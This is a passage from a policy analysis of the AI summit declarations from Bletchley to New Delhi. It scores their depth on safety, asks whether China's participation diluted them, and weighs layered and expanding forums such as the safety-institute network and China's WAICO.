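The right-hand column lists voluntary projects, principles and reference documents. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times. Governments "take note of" most of the initiatives, so they can endorse the declaration without joining any of them.

The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" never appear. The passage on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley. In it, governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits, and say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that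 "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

It is unclear whether "security" here means protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting a country from people who misuse AI, or both. A government could comply by encouraging companies to use strong passwords. The Trusted AI Commons, the collection of tools and benchmarks in the table, might become useful for safety if contributors included tests for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration contains no request for them.

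The governments in Paris had at least praised the earlier summits, mentioned human rights and supported the UN panel and dialogue. The New Delhi Declaration includes none of this and does not contain the word "governance". DFRLab found the omission of the two UN bodies particularly striking because the UN intends them to be its central venues for AI governance.

Some news reports made the declaration sound more protective than it is. Swissinfo's headline, *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*, comes from a machine-assisted translation from French, while the official English text uses "secure", not "safe". *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists "ethical safeguards and transparency" among the declaration's ambitions, but the text mentions neither ethics nor transparency. Even DFRLab, a critic, credited governments with acknowledging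 AI's risks.

### From the February draft to 91 endorsements

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft, marked "revised", that the Council's secretariat sent to EU governments on 10 February. The only later changes were corrections to grammar and spelling, the removal of a blank for the number of countries, and the completed list of endorsers. The governments had therefore settled the substance, including the passages on security and the voluntary initiatives, at least nine days before 19 February, the date in the declaration's preamble.

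The Indian government published the declaration two days after that date. Nolan reports that it was widely expected on Friday 20 February but appeared late on Saturday. The delay evidently added no substance, though it may have given governments more time to endorse the text. On Friday, India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories. On Saturday evening, the state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88. Swissinfo specifies that these were 86 countries and two international organisations. The headline of Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, does not make this distinction.

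Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Belgrade embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still reported a total of 91 in the second half of March.

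The New Delhi Declaration has broader support than any earlier summit text. Its endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. It is the first joint text from these summits since Bletchley that both the United States and China have endorsed. Nearly all frontier development takes place in those two countries, so the declaration covers nearly all of it, but it imposes almost no obligations.

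Britain's endorsement is difficult to reconcile with its explanation in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration provides no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris Statement did, and it does not address the harder questions about national security. Britain might have lowered its expectations for summit texts since Paris, wanted to avoid a second refusal, or had other reasons in Paris than those it gave. In any of these cases, the two stated reasons would not reliably predict which texts Britain will sign.

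Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, describes China as "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. He also calls China India's strategic adversary, but does not say that the rivalry kept its delegates away. China had attended the ministers' session in Seoul without signing their text. It was able to endorse the New Delhi declaration despite sending few people because governments had settled the wording beforehand.

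### An endorsement alongside a rejection of global governance

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The day before India published the declaration, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so must be local. He thought too many international forums, including the UN dialogue, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared the likely result with nuclear power, whose promise he thought had gone unrealised for decades. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" hinders competition, protects dominant companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that control in the name of safety makes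 it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

This argument is stronger against expensive national regulation than against the earlier summit texts. A small company may struggle to pay for compliance that a large one can afford. But the testing provisions at Bletchley and Seoul dealt with frontier models, which few developing countries have companies able to build, so the provisions would hardly have shut those countries out.

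Kratsios said that rules that safeguard the public interest are needed to earn people's trust, and he preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. Much of his speech promoted American exports, with new financing for developing countries that buy American AI and a programme to include foreign companies in American-built systems.

The United States could reject global governance and endorse the New Delhi Declaration without contradicting itself, because the declaration creates no international rules and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". But Kratsios had also advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and critics might well describe the declaration that way.

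Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even though the administration opposes new international bodies. That would be a change from Paris, where Washington refused to sign a text that was also non-binding. But the New Delhi text lacks the references to the United Nations that Washington had reportedly disliked, so the endorsement could equally show that Washington will sign once the passages it dislikes are removed.

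### How critics and defenders judged New Delhi

DFRLab criticised the declaration for having no enforceable safety standards, shared research agenda or concrete way of dealing with known harms such as bias and the misuse of surveillance. It partly defended the organisers by noting that the earlier summits had not been designed to produce binding standards either. This is true, but the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which was also non-binding, described specific dangers and a plan with a date.

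A better defence is that the summit had a different purpose. DFRLab thought the summit's attention to health, agriculture, education and livelihoods was a useful corrective to debates confined to existential risk or corporate competition. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a company that audits AI systems, told Perrigo she liked that the framing made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare. A text about sharing AI's benefits may be valuable to countries that fear being left behind. But it cannot replace an agreement on catastrophic risk, and governments in New Delhi adopted no separate joint text on that subject.

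At the summit, companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, complained that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

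Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more generous. In an article about the governments' declaration, Swissinfo quotes him as telling the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely insignificant". Nolan reports a very similar remark but applies it to the companies' promises, which is more plausible because the governments' declaration contains hardly any commitments. In both accounts Russell hoped that governments would follow with binding agreements to protect their people, so he was praising a first step rather than the declaration's treatment of safety.

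Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, questioned how much a global conversation of this size could achieve. He saw nothing to force a worldwide agreement, because frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China. He told Perrigo that most other countries' views were not really needed.

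## Whether China caused the vague wording

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but none of the other joint texts from those summits or the Seoul summit. The texts it endorsed contain less about dangerous AI than the others, as critics in 2023 would have expected. But this difference could have other causes, since the summits also grew, later hosts had different aims, and the United States changed government. China may also have endorsed only texts that were already mild.

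### Six texts and seven tests

The table shows how each text scores on seven yes-or-no tests of depth. A passage counts only if it concerns dangers from advanced AI, so the energy observatory in the Paris Statement does not count. A passage about these dangers can count even if its verbs are weak. The Seoul Declaration and its annex share a column because the leaders adopted them together.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
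|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China endorsed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Governmental parties | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 91 countries and organisations |
| Host's aim | Agree on frontier risks | Test models with partners | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Investment, public-interest AI | Access and development |
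| 1. Names large-scale harm | Yes: "catastrophic" | No: "critical" risks | No: "broad range of risks" | No: "severe" risks | No: information only | No: "security aspects" |
| 2. Names specific hazards | Yes: cyber, biotechnology, control | No: broad domains | No: none | Yes: weapons, deception, replication | No: information integrity only | No: none |
| 3. Sets a threshold task | No: optional risk categories | No: testing methods only | No: notes companies' promises | Yes: define severe risk | No: none | No: none |
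| 4. Assigns work to a body | No: loose research network | Yes: Britain's institute | Yes: safety institutes | Yes: safety institutes | No: energy and UN bodies | No: voluntary platforms |
| 5. Sets a date for work | No: next meeting only | Yes: models due in 2024 | No: next meeting only | Yes: before the French summit | No: later meetings only | No: none |
| 6. Provides for testing or sharing results | No: left to developers | Yes: before and after release | Yes: steps that "may" follow | Yes: external evaluations | No: none | No: optional benchmarks |
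| 7. Provides for verification | No: no checks | No: no checks | No: no checks | No: no checks | No: no checks | No: no checks |
| Score | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The texts without China average 3.3 points, and those with China average 0.7. The contrast is sharper on the last five tests, which concern action. All three texts that China endorsed score zero on those tests, while the others score between two and four.

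Some of the scores are debatable. A stricter scorer would take both points from the Seoul Declaration, because its annex only lists steps that governments might take. A more generous scorer could give the Bletchley Declaration two more points, because the UK government's copy includes support for a safety research network and an agenda item on "tools for safety testing". That scorer would also add two points for Paris (information integrity and the planned UN panel) and one each for New Delhi, the testing statement and the Ministerial Statement. The gap between the averages falls from 2.7 points in the table to 2.0 under the stricter scoring and 1.7 under the more generous scoring, but it does not change direction.

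The scoring also gives every point the same weight, although a date for a piece of work is probably worth more than an alarming adjective. A verification clause, which none of the texts has, would be worth more than either.

### What different pairs of texts can separate

Comparing texts in pairs helps to hold some of the possible causes constant.

| Pair | Much the same | Different | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
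| Bletchley Declaration and testing statement | Host, date, American government | China, number of parties | 2 and 3 |
| Bletchley Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Number of parties, American government | China, lead host, six months of work | 2 and 5 |
| Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | No Chinese endorsement, hosts, American government | Number of parties, leaders or ministers | 2 and 5 |
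| Bletchley Declaration and Paris Statement | Chinese endorsement | Host, number of parties, American government, American and British endorsement | 2 and 0 |
| Paris Statement and New Delhi Declaration | Chinese endorsement, American government | Host, number of parties, American and British endorsement | 0 and 0 |

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement most strongly support the view that China's presence weakens a text. The number of parties barely changed, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The host changed only partly, because Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul meeting. But ministers at Seoul could build on six more months of work, which may explain some of the extra detail in their statement.

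The two Bletchley texts avoid that problem because governments issued them a day apart. But 17 governments besides China were also missing from the testing statement, and any of them might have resisted a government role in testing. Six months later, 15 of those 17, all but Brazil and Ireland, signed the Ministerial Statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' copy. That statement recognises such a role in weaker words. Most of the 17 therefore probably had no deep objection to the idea, which makes China a likelier obstacle than the size of the group. However, it is possible that nobody proposed the idea to the full group in 2023.

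If China was an obstacle, its delegates' presence was not enough to weaken the text. They attended the ministers' session in Seoul, and the passages on weapons, deception and thresholds survived. A country can dilute a text only if the host needs its signature. Sunak had invited China to Bletchley against opposition within his own party, so a declaration without China's name would have embarrassed him. In Seoul, South Korea and Britain evidently accepted a statement without China's signature.

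Among the texts with fewer signatories, the number of signatories explains little about how vague the wording is. In Seoul, 28 parties adopted a deeper text than 11 parties had the day before. The number may matter more for a text with as many signatories as the Paris statement, as CSIS suggested. But mild wording can also attract more signatories. Three countries joined the New Delhi Declaration after India had published it, so they cannot have weakened its wording.

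### The hosts and the American government

For the Paris summit, the leaked drafts are better evidence than the list of signatories. The French organisers' draft of 30 January 2025, which Transformer printed in full, is almost identical to the final statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The three sentences on trust and safety did not change. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

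The January draft also had the final wording on AI governance. It lacked the mapping that appears in the Council of the European Union's copy of 7 February, so either the organisers added the mapping and then removed it, or the Council's copy came from an older version.

The organisers had their own reasons to leave catastrophic risk out of the text. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had recently dismissed such risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, and claimed there was no evidence for them. President Macron wanted the summit to convey optimism and attract investment. The text would probably have omitted catastrophic risk even if China had not attended.

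The organisers' treatment of the United States also suggests that China did not cause the vague wording. Bradley doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The French kept those themes and lost the American signature, so they were not simply tailoring the text to the least willing government, at least when that government was the United States. They might have been more accommodating to Beijing, but no published draft contains a stronger safety passage that they later cut.

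The change of American government came too late to explain most of the Paris text. President Trump took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on the leaked draft, and the summit had been turning from safety towards "action" for months. French officials had known since November who would be president and could have adjusted early, but then they would presumably have changed the language on diversity first.

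If one government was responsible for New Delhi dropping the Paris references to human rights and to the UN panel and dialogue, it was more likely the United States than China. China endorsed both texts and generally favours a larger role for the United Nations, so it had little reason to ask for the UN passage to be removed. The United States did have a reason, since its administration, as Brookings notes, has criticised multilateral organisations broadly and withdrawn from several.

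But India may have left those passages out without any pressure. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh (2026) introduces a collection of essays on the summit and describes a summit series that began with existential risk and had shifted to AI's practical effects by New Delhi. India organised the work around themes such as human capital, inclusion and AI for science. Perrigo thought the event was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India's AI industry as a diplomatic meeting. The Council of the European Union's draft of 10 February 2026 is marked "revised" but does not identify who asked for the revisions.

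No negotiator appears to have published an account of which government requested which words at any of the four summits. The published analyses compare finished texts or leaked drafts, which can show when the wording changed but rarely who wanted the change.

### Selection

As with treaties, China may have signed the weak texts only because they were already mild. If so, a host that left China out would get the same text with one fewer signature.

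The Ministerial Statement fits the selection explanation well, because the text was relatively specific and China attended but did not join it. Paris fits too, because the safety passage was weak before the delegates arrived. The Bletchley Declaration fits less neatly, because China accepted the word "catastrophic" and all the named hazards. But the declaration gives governments no task that might involve outsiders examining a country's models. China may therefore decide which texts to join based on what they would require of it, and care less about how severe they say the danger is.

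Dilution and selection are also hard to tell apart if a host softens its first draft because it expects China to refuse. Only the host's internal papers would show whether it did this or never wanted the stronger passage.

### The declarations on military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), shows selection more clearly because the subject and format stayed roughly the same while the texts became more demanding. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries including China endorsed what DW describes as a modest "call to action" with no legal commitment to act.

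The second was the Seoul meeting of September 2024, where China did not sign the "Blueprint for Action", the text on human control of nuclear weapons. The blueprint also covered technical, ethical and operational matters and emphasized international law, human oversight and risk assessment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

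The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first meeting had been more about shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action. He accepted that some countries would not join, saying "we will never have the whole world on board". The hosts could also have foreseen China's objection, since GZERO Media reports that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to commit to human control of nuclear decisions. The hosts kept the passage, and China did not sign. If they had needed China's signature, they would probably have had to soften or drop the passage, which is the trade-off that critics of inclusion describe.

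Two facts complicate this reading. India and Israel also attended and declined to sign, so the stronger text put off governments that have little in common with Beijing. China also accepted human control of nuclear weapons in a joint statement with the United States two months later. Its objection in Seoul may have been to another part of the blueprint, or to accepting human control in a forum run by American allies before it had agreed on it with the United States. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says China's reasons were "likely" strategic, but this is a guess.

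The third meeting took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only about 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its text, and China and the United States were not among them. Two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. By then both were refusing a text on how their armed forces should use AI and accepting one that required nothing of them. An explanation that applies only to China doesn't account for the United States doing the same.

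### Agreements made without China

If China were the main cause of vague wording, agreements among Western governments alone should be noticeably more precise. Two agreements from the same period provide mixed evidence for this.

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started as G7 chair. In the code, the G7 asks companies to take eleven kinds of action, including internal and external testing of their models. The risks it lists include help with biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. A small group without China thus wrote a text that was more specific about hazards and testing than the Bletchley Declaration, while the same American president was in office.

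But the code is addressed to companies, which may ignore it. The G7 governments did not promise to test anything themselves or to penalise developers that failed to comply. An OECD reporting scheme that began in February 2025 relies on companies volunteering to describe their own practices. Governments can agree on detail more easily when companies have to do the work, so the code is weak evidence of what seven friendly governments would accept for themselves.

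The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a harder test because it is a binding treaty. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members joined the negotiations, but China did not.

During the negotiations, the United States and some of its allies reportedly wanted to keep private companies largely outside the treaty, while the European Commission wanted them covered. The final treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the same duties or address the risks through other measures. The treaty also exempts national defence and lets countries exclude activities that protect national security.

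Consensus theory predicts this kind of redrafting, and here the reluctant party was a Western government. The exemptions matter for dangerous AI because private companies build nearly all frontier models. The treaty is still deeper than any summit declaration in one respect, because it binds the countries that ratify it. Letting each country choose how to treat companies also left the more willing governments free to do more, much as Gilligan's separate obligations would. The treaty was weakened even though China did not take part, but nobody can say how much weaker it would have been if China had.

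By contrast, the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 involved China and every other member state. The United States drafted it and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of a much smaller group praised it for having "solidified the global understanding" that AI systems need safeguards. It is not binding, it covers only non-military AI, and it sets no threshold, deadline or check. It could be vague because it had to suit 193 governments, because it needed China's support, or because it is about sustainable development. Any of these would explain the wording, so the resolution does little to show which one did. It does undermine the claim that China refuses on principle to support an American text on safe AI.

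### How much so few texts can prove

With only six summit texts, a pattern can easily arise by chance. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six, two give a combined score as low as that of the three China endorsed. If China had nothing to do with depth, a score this low would still occur one time in ten. On the five tests of action alone, it would occur one time in twenty.

Timing fits the full scores about as well. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six texts, only one contains both texts that score zero, Paris and New Delhi. These are also the only two that governments wrote after January 2025, the two with the most signatories, and the two whose hosts cared least about catastrophic risk. No statistical method can separate causes that always occur together. Ministers at Seoul also borrowed from both Bletchley documents, so the texts are not independent and these figures understate the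 uncertainty.

The table lacks the most useful comparison, a text from after January 2025 that China did not endorse. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the United States and its allies would still write something like the Seoul Ministerial Statement if China stayed away. The American refusals in Paris and A Coruña give some reason to doubt that they would.

The texts are also non-binding, so China's absence from the Ministerial Statement does not show that it would do less than the governments that signed.

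The need for China's signature probably limited the Bletchley Declaration, mainly by keeping out any government role in testing. Comparing the declaration with the texts of the following day and the following May supports this but falls well short of proving it. China is much less likely to have caused the vagueness of the Paris and New Delhi texts, since the hosts' aims are enough to explain it and American objections account for some of the later omissions. Drafts of the Bletchley Declaration with each government's comments would be better evidence than the finished texts, but Britain does not appear to have published them.

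## Forums with an inner group, and forums that add members later

A forum that needs China's signature may have to soften its text, but one that leaves China out covers only part of the danger. Two designs try to avoid this choice. In a layered forum, a wide outer group endorses general statements while a smaller inner group does detailed work. In an expanding forum, a few willing states set the rules first, and others join later on the same terms.

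The earlier example of five governments negotiating over AI tests shows the difference. Government E would accept a depth of 3 at most, while the other four could agree on 6. In a layered forum, all five sign a statement at 3, and A, B, C and D also work together at 6. In an expanding forum, those four adopt a text at 6 and let E join whenever it accepts 6. Both designs stop E from lowering what the others do among themselves, but neither gets E to do more than 3, so the deeper agreement doesn't cover E's models.

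### Who decides, and what newcomers must accept

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for a layered forum on AI safety. Written shortly before the network's first meeting, it proposes three tiers of membership.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What members may do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources |
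| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources, watch decisions without voting |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and give expert advice |

The core members make the decisions, and newcomers to the lower tiers have few obligations beyond contributing to the work. Adan and colleagues warn that as membership grows, cooperation may end up "settling for the lowest common denominator". They propose giving each subject to a working group of the members best placed to handle it. Some of these groups would last for only one project, which would suit a trial with Chinese institutions because any difficulties would end with the project.

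They suggest two ways to include China. The Chinese government could become an associate member. China's safety work is fairly advanced, but this tier could also include countries that core members hesitate to work with closely. Or the network could admit Chinese research centres and individual scientists as observers.

Either way, China would have no vote, and Chinese institutions already object to unequal membership. In April 2026, 16 scientific societies called for all countries to take part equally in AI governance and opposed "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. A few weeks earlier, their parent association had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that barred some Chinese scholars because of a US sanctions list. The societies do not speak for the government, but the boycott shows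 that exclusion can end existing contacts.

In a forum that adds members later, the founders write the rules and newcomers must accept them. Downs and colleagues favoured starting small for this reason. Air Street Press's 2023 argument that democracies should agree first leads to the same design, as do Amodei's three steps. The main weakness is that China is less likely to adopt a framework it had no part in shaping, as participants in GovAI's workshop pointed out.

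A rival may also have no reason to join, because it benefits from the founders' safer models without joining. The founders could withhold their testing methods from outsiders, as members of trade agreements withhold lower tariffs, but that might leave the rival's models more dangerous. They could also relax their rules to attract the rival, but the agreement would then be about as shallow as the one they started small to avoid.

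### The network of AI safety institutes

The network is the closest thing to an inner group in the summit series. Leaders of ten countries and the EU planned it in the Seoul Statement of Intent (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU.

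Before the first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) asked what the network was trying to achieve and by when. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives a partial answer. The members planned to share research, build common practices for testing advanced models, develop shared ways of interpreting the results, and make tools available to countries "at all levels of development". They set no dates. All four plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the statement says only that the work "may include" joint testing. The members thus kept the same kind of discretion that governments had kept at Bletchley, even though China did not take part this time.

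The wording matters less here than in a summit declaration, because the institutes have staff who can do the work even if no text requires it. Limits on what they can share are a bigger constraint. Adan and colleagues see little risk in exchanging testing software or advice on setting up an institute. They expect more reluctance to share the design of a company's model or techniques for drawing out its full abilities during a test, since others could use this knowledge to build stronger systems. Some test results, such as how well a model helps with cyberattacks, also bear on national security.

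For these reasons they would keep methods for the most sensitive tests among governments that already share intelligence. They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Companies voluntarily let the British and American institutes test such models, probably in part because those governments could put pressure on them, which the network cannot do. The inner group would therefore have a smaller group inside it. The 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, carried out by the British and American institutes alone, follows this pattern, although that model was Chinese.

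Adan and colleagues would also leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. They thought that institutes could compare ways of reducing risk, but that this decision depends more on values than on evidence. The severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul required such a decision, so even a very successful network of this kind would not have replaced those thresholds.

### A new name and a first guide

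In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK's AI minister spoke mainly of trust and adoption.

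*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presents the change as part of a wider pattern. Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change in the network's work may be smaller than the new name suggests, since testing was one of its four original tasks. But the mission statement had also included suggesting ways to reduce harm, which measurement alone does not do.

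The network finished its first joint guide in 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers four stages of their work:

1. Deciding what a test is meant to find out, and choosing suitable benchmarks.
2. Running and scoring tests in ways that make the results comparable.
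3. Improving the test until it shows what the model can really do.
4. Keeping proper logs and finding errors.

Individual institutes have also written about open questions. Canada's institute argues that testers should publish as much as possible about their methods but hold back details that could help someone misuse a model, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. France's institute advises testers with little time or money to first ask what decision a test will inform. The members plan to agree next on practices for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

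This work is useful and fairly specific, but the network took more than a year and a half to produce the first guide, and the guide does not require anyone to test anything. Because the guide is public, a laboratory in Beijing can follow it without China becoming a member. A group that works on methods can therefore gain some breadth by publishing them, which it cannot do with confidential test results.

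The network does not appear to have published a position on China. AISI lists the same ten members as in 2024, and neither its account of the network nor the British government's mentions associate members or observers. No published rule excludes China, which seems to remain outside because nobody has invited it.

### China's counterpart body

While the network was forming, ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* described an awkward choice for Beijing. China could set up a Western-style institute to join a Western-led group, but it had no assurance of being admitted and might embarrass itself by asking.

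In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris summit. They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. The subtitle of DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as an attempt "to take a seat at the table" after the network left China out.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the institute, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The researchers found that the institute's main purpose was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other institutes. It also advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner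 of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, among them Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. This means the government does not have to choose one of them as the national authority. The association does not test models itself, but several members do. Their tests range from checking for content the government considers harmful to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

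They believe that many of the experts involved in CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Geopolitechs was more sceptical, calling CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Both accounts date from the association's first months, so it may have developed since. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 gave it a chance to meet foreign counterparts.

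CnAISDA's coalition structure is a weak reason to keep it out of the network, because the Canadian and French institutes are also coalitions and both are members. India's institute is a coalition too but is not a member, so being outside the network isn't always a sign of rivalry. A better objection is that CnAISDA has no test results of its own to exchange and its relationship with the state is unclear. Even if it agreed to a common method, Chinese regulators and companies would not be committed to using it. Observer status would suit CnAISDA fairly well. Three of the organisations that Adan and colleagues suggested as Chinese partners either belong to CnAISDA or are part of Tsinghua.

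### The United Nations and the risk of rival forums

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an obvious candidate for a wide outer group, because China takes part in the UN on equal terms and no host has to decide whom to invite. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Swiss communications minister Albert Rösti told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

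Afterwards Rösti said that the UN should establish a "minimum framework" and that the industry would need a scheme to certify companies that follow good practice. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* also quotes him as wanting "not too much" regulation. In effect this is a layered design, with the UN as an outer layer that sets only basic rules. But it leaves open who would write the detailed certification standards, and a group that wrote them without China could face the same resentment. The American objections to the UN dialogue, which Kratsios voiced in New Delhi, are another obstacle.

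A Chinese envoy said on 5 July that China favours governing AI within the UN framework, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The envoy was speaking in Geneva at the launch of a UN-backed network of centres for AI training and exchange. China founded its own organisation eleven days later.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) emphasises that the founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project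 that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. It adds that any state may join, and that the Council can admit non-members as observers and set up working groups.

China founded WAICO, an expanding forum in which the United States would be a newcomer. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, signed the agreement on 16 July. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. SESEC counted 37 members by 7 August, and The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* gives 38.

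This growth is weak evidence of depth. WAICO's three priorities are to help countries build AI capacity, match those that need the technology with suppliers, and support the UN. Its aims include reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but its priorities include no work on dangerous models. WAICO may attract members by offering assistance, as some of the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied seem to have done. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. Any rules WAICO adopted on frontier AI would cover Chinese developers and few others.

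The United States also launched a partnership on the supply chains behind AI, Pax Silica, with six other countries in December 2025, and 25 countries have now signed its declaration. All seven founders except Israel also belong to the network of institutes. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity. The Next Web reports that the State Department then drafted a letter advising these countries against "duplicative initiatives" and warning that a country that joins every group really belongs to none. The department had not sent the letter as of the report, and the draft named neither China nor WAICO.

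Each side says the other is dividing the world. A Chinese trade scholar accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" across the global market. In a Global Times interview, *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026), the Chinese engineer Gong Ke said that China was not seeking competition with any nation. Brookings' background guide for a policy dialogue on 23 July is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

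The membership lists support that view. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes, and only Kenya and Indonesia have joined WAICO after signing the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The two organisations do different work, so for now a country can belong to both without facing contradictory rules. The greater danger is that each bloc may treat membership of the other's forum as disloyalty. An expanding forum depends on outsiders wanting to join, and they have less reason to if a rival offers them training and technology on easier terms. Neither group brings the two leading AI powers together, which leaves that to the UN, the summits and direct talks between Washington and Beijing (the subject of the next section).

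### What Switzerland has planned for 2027

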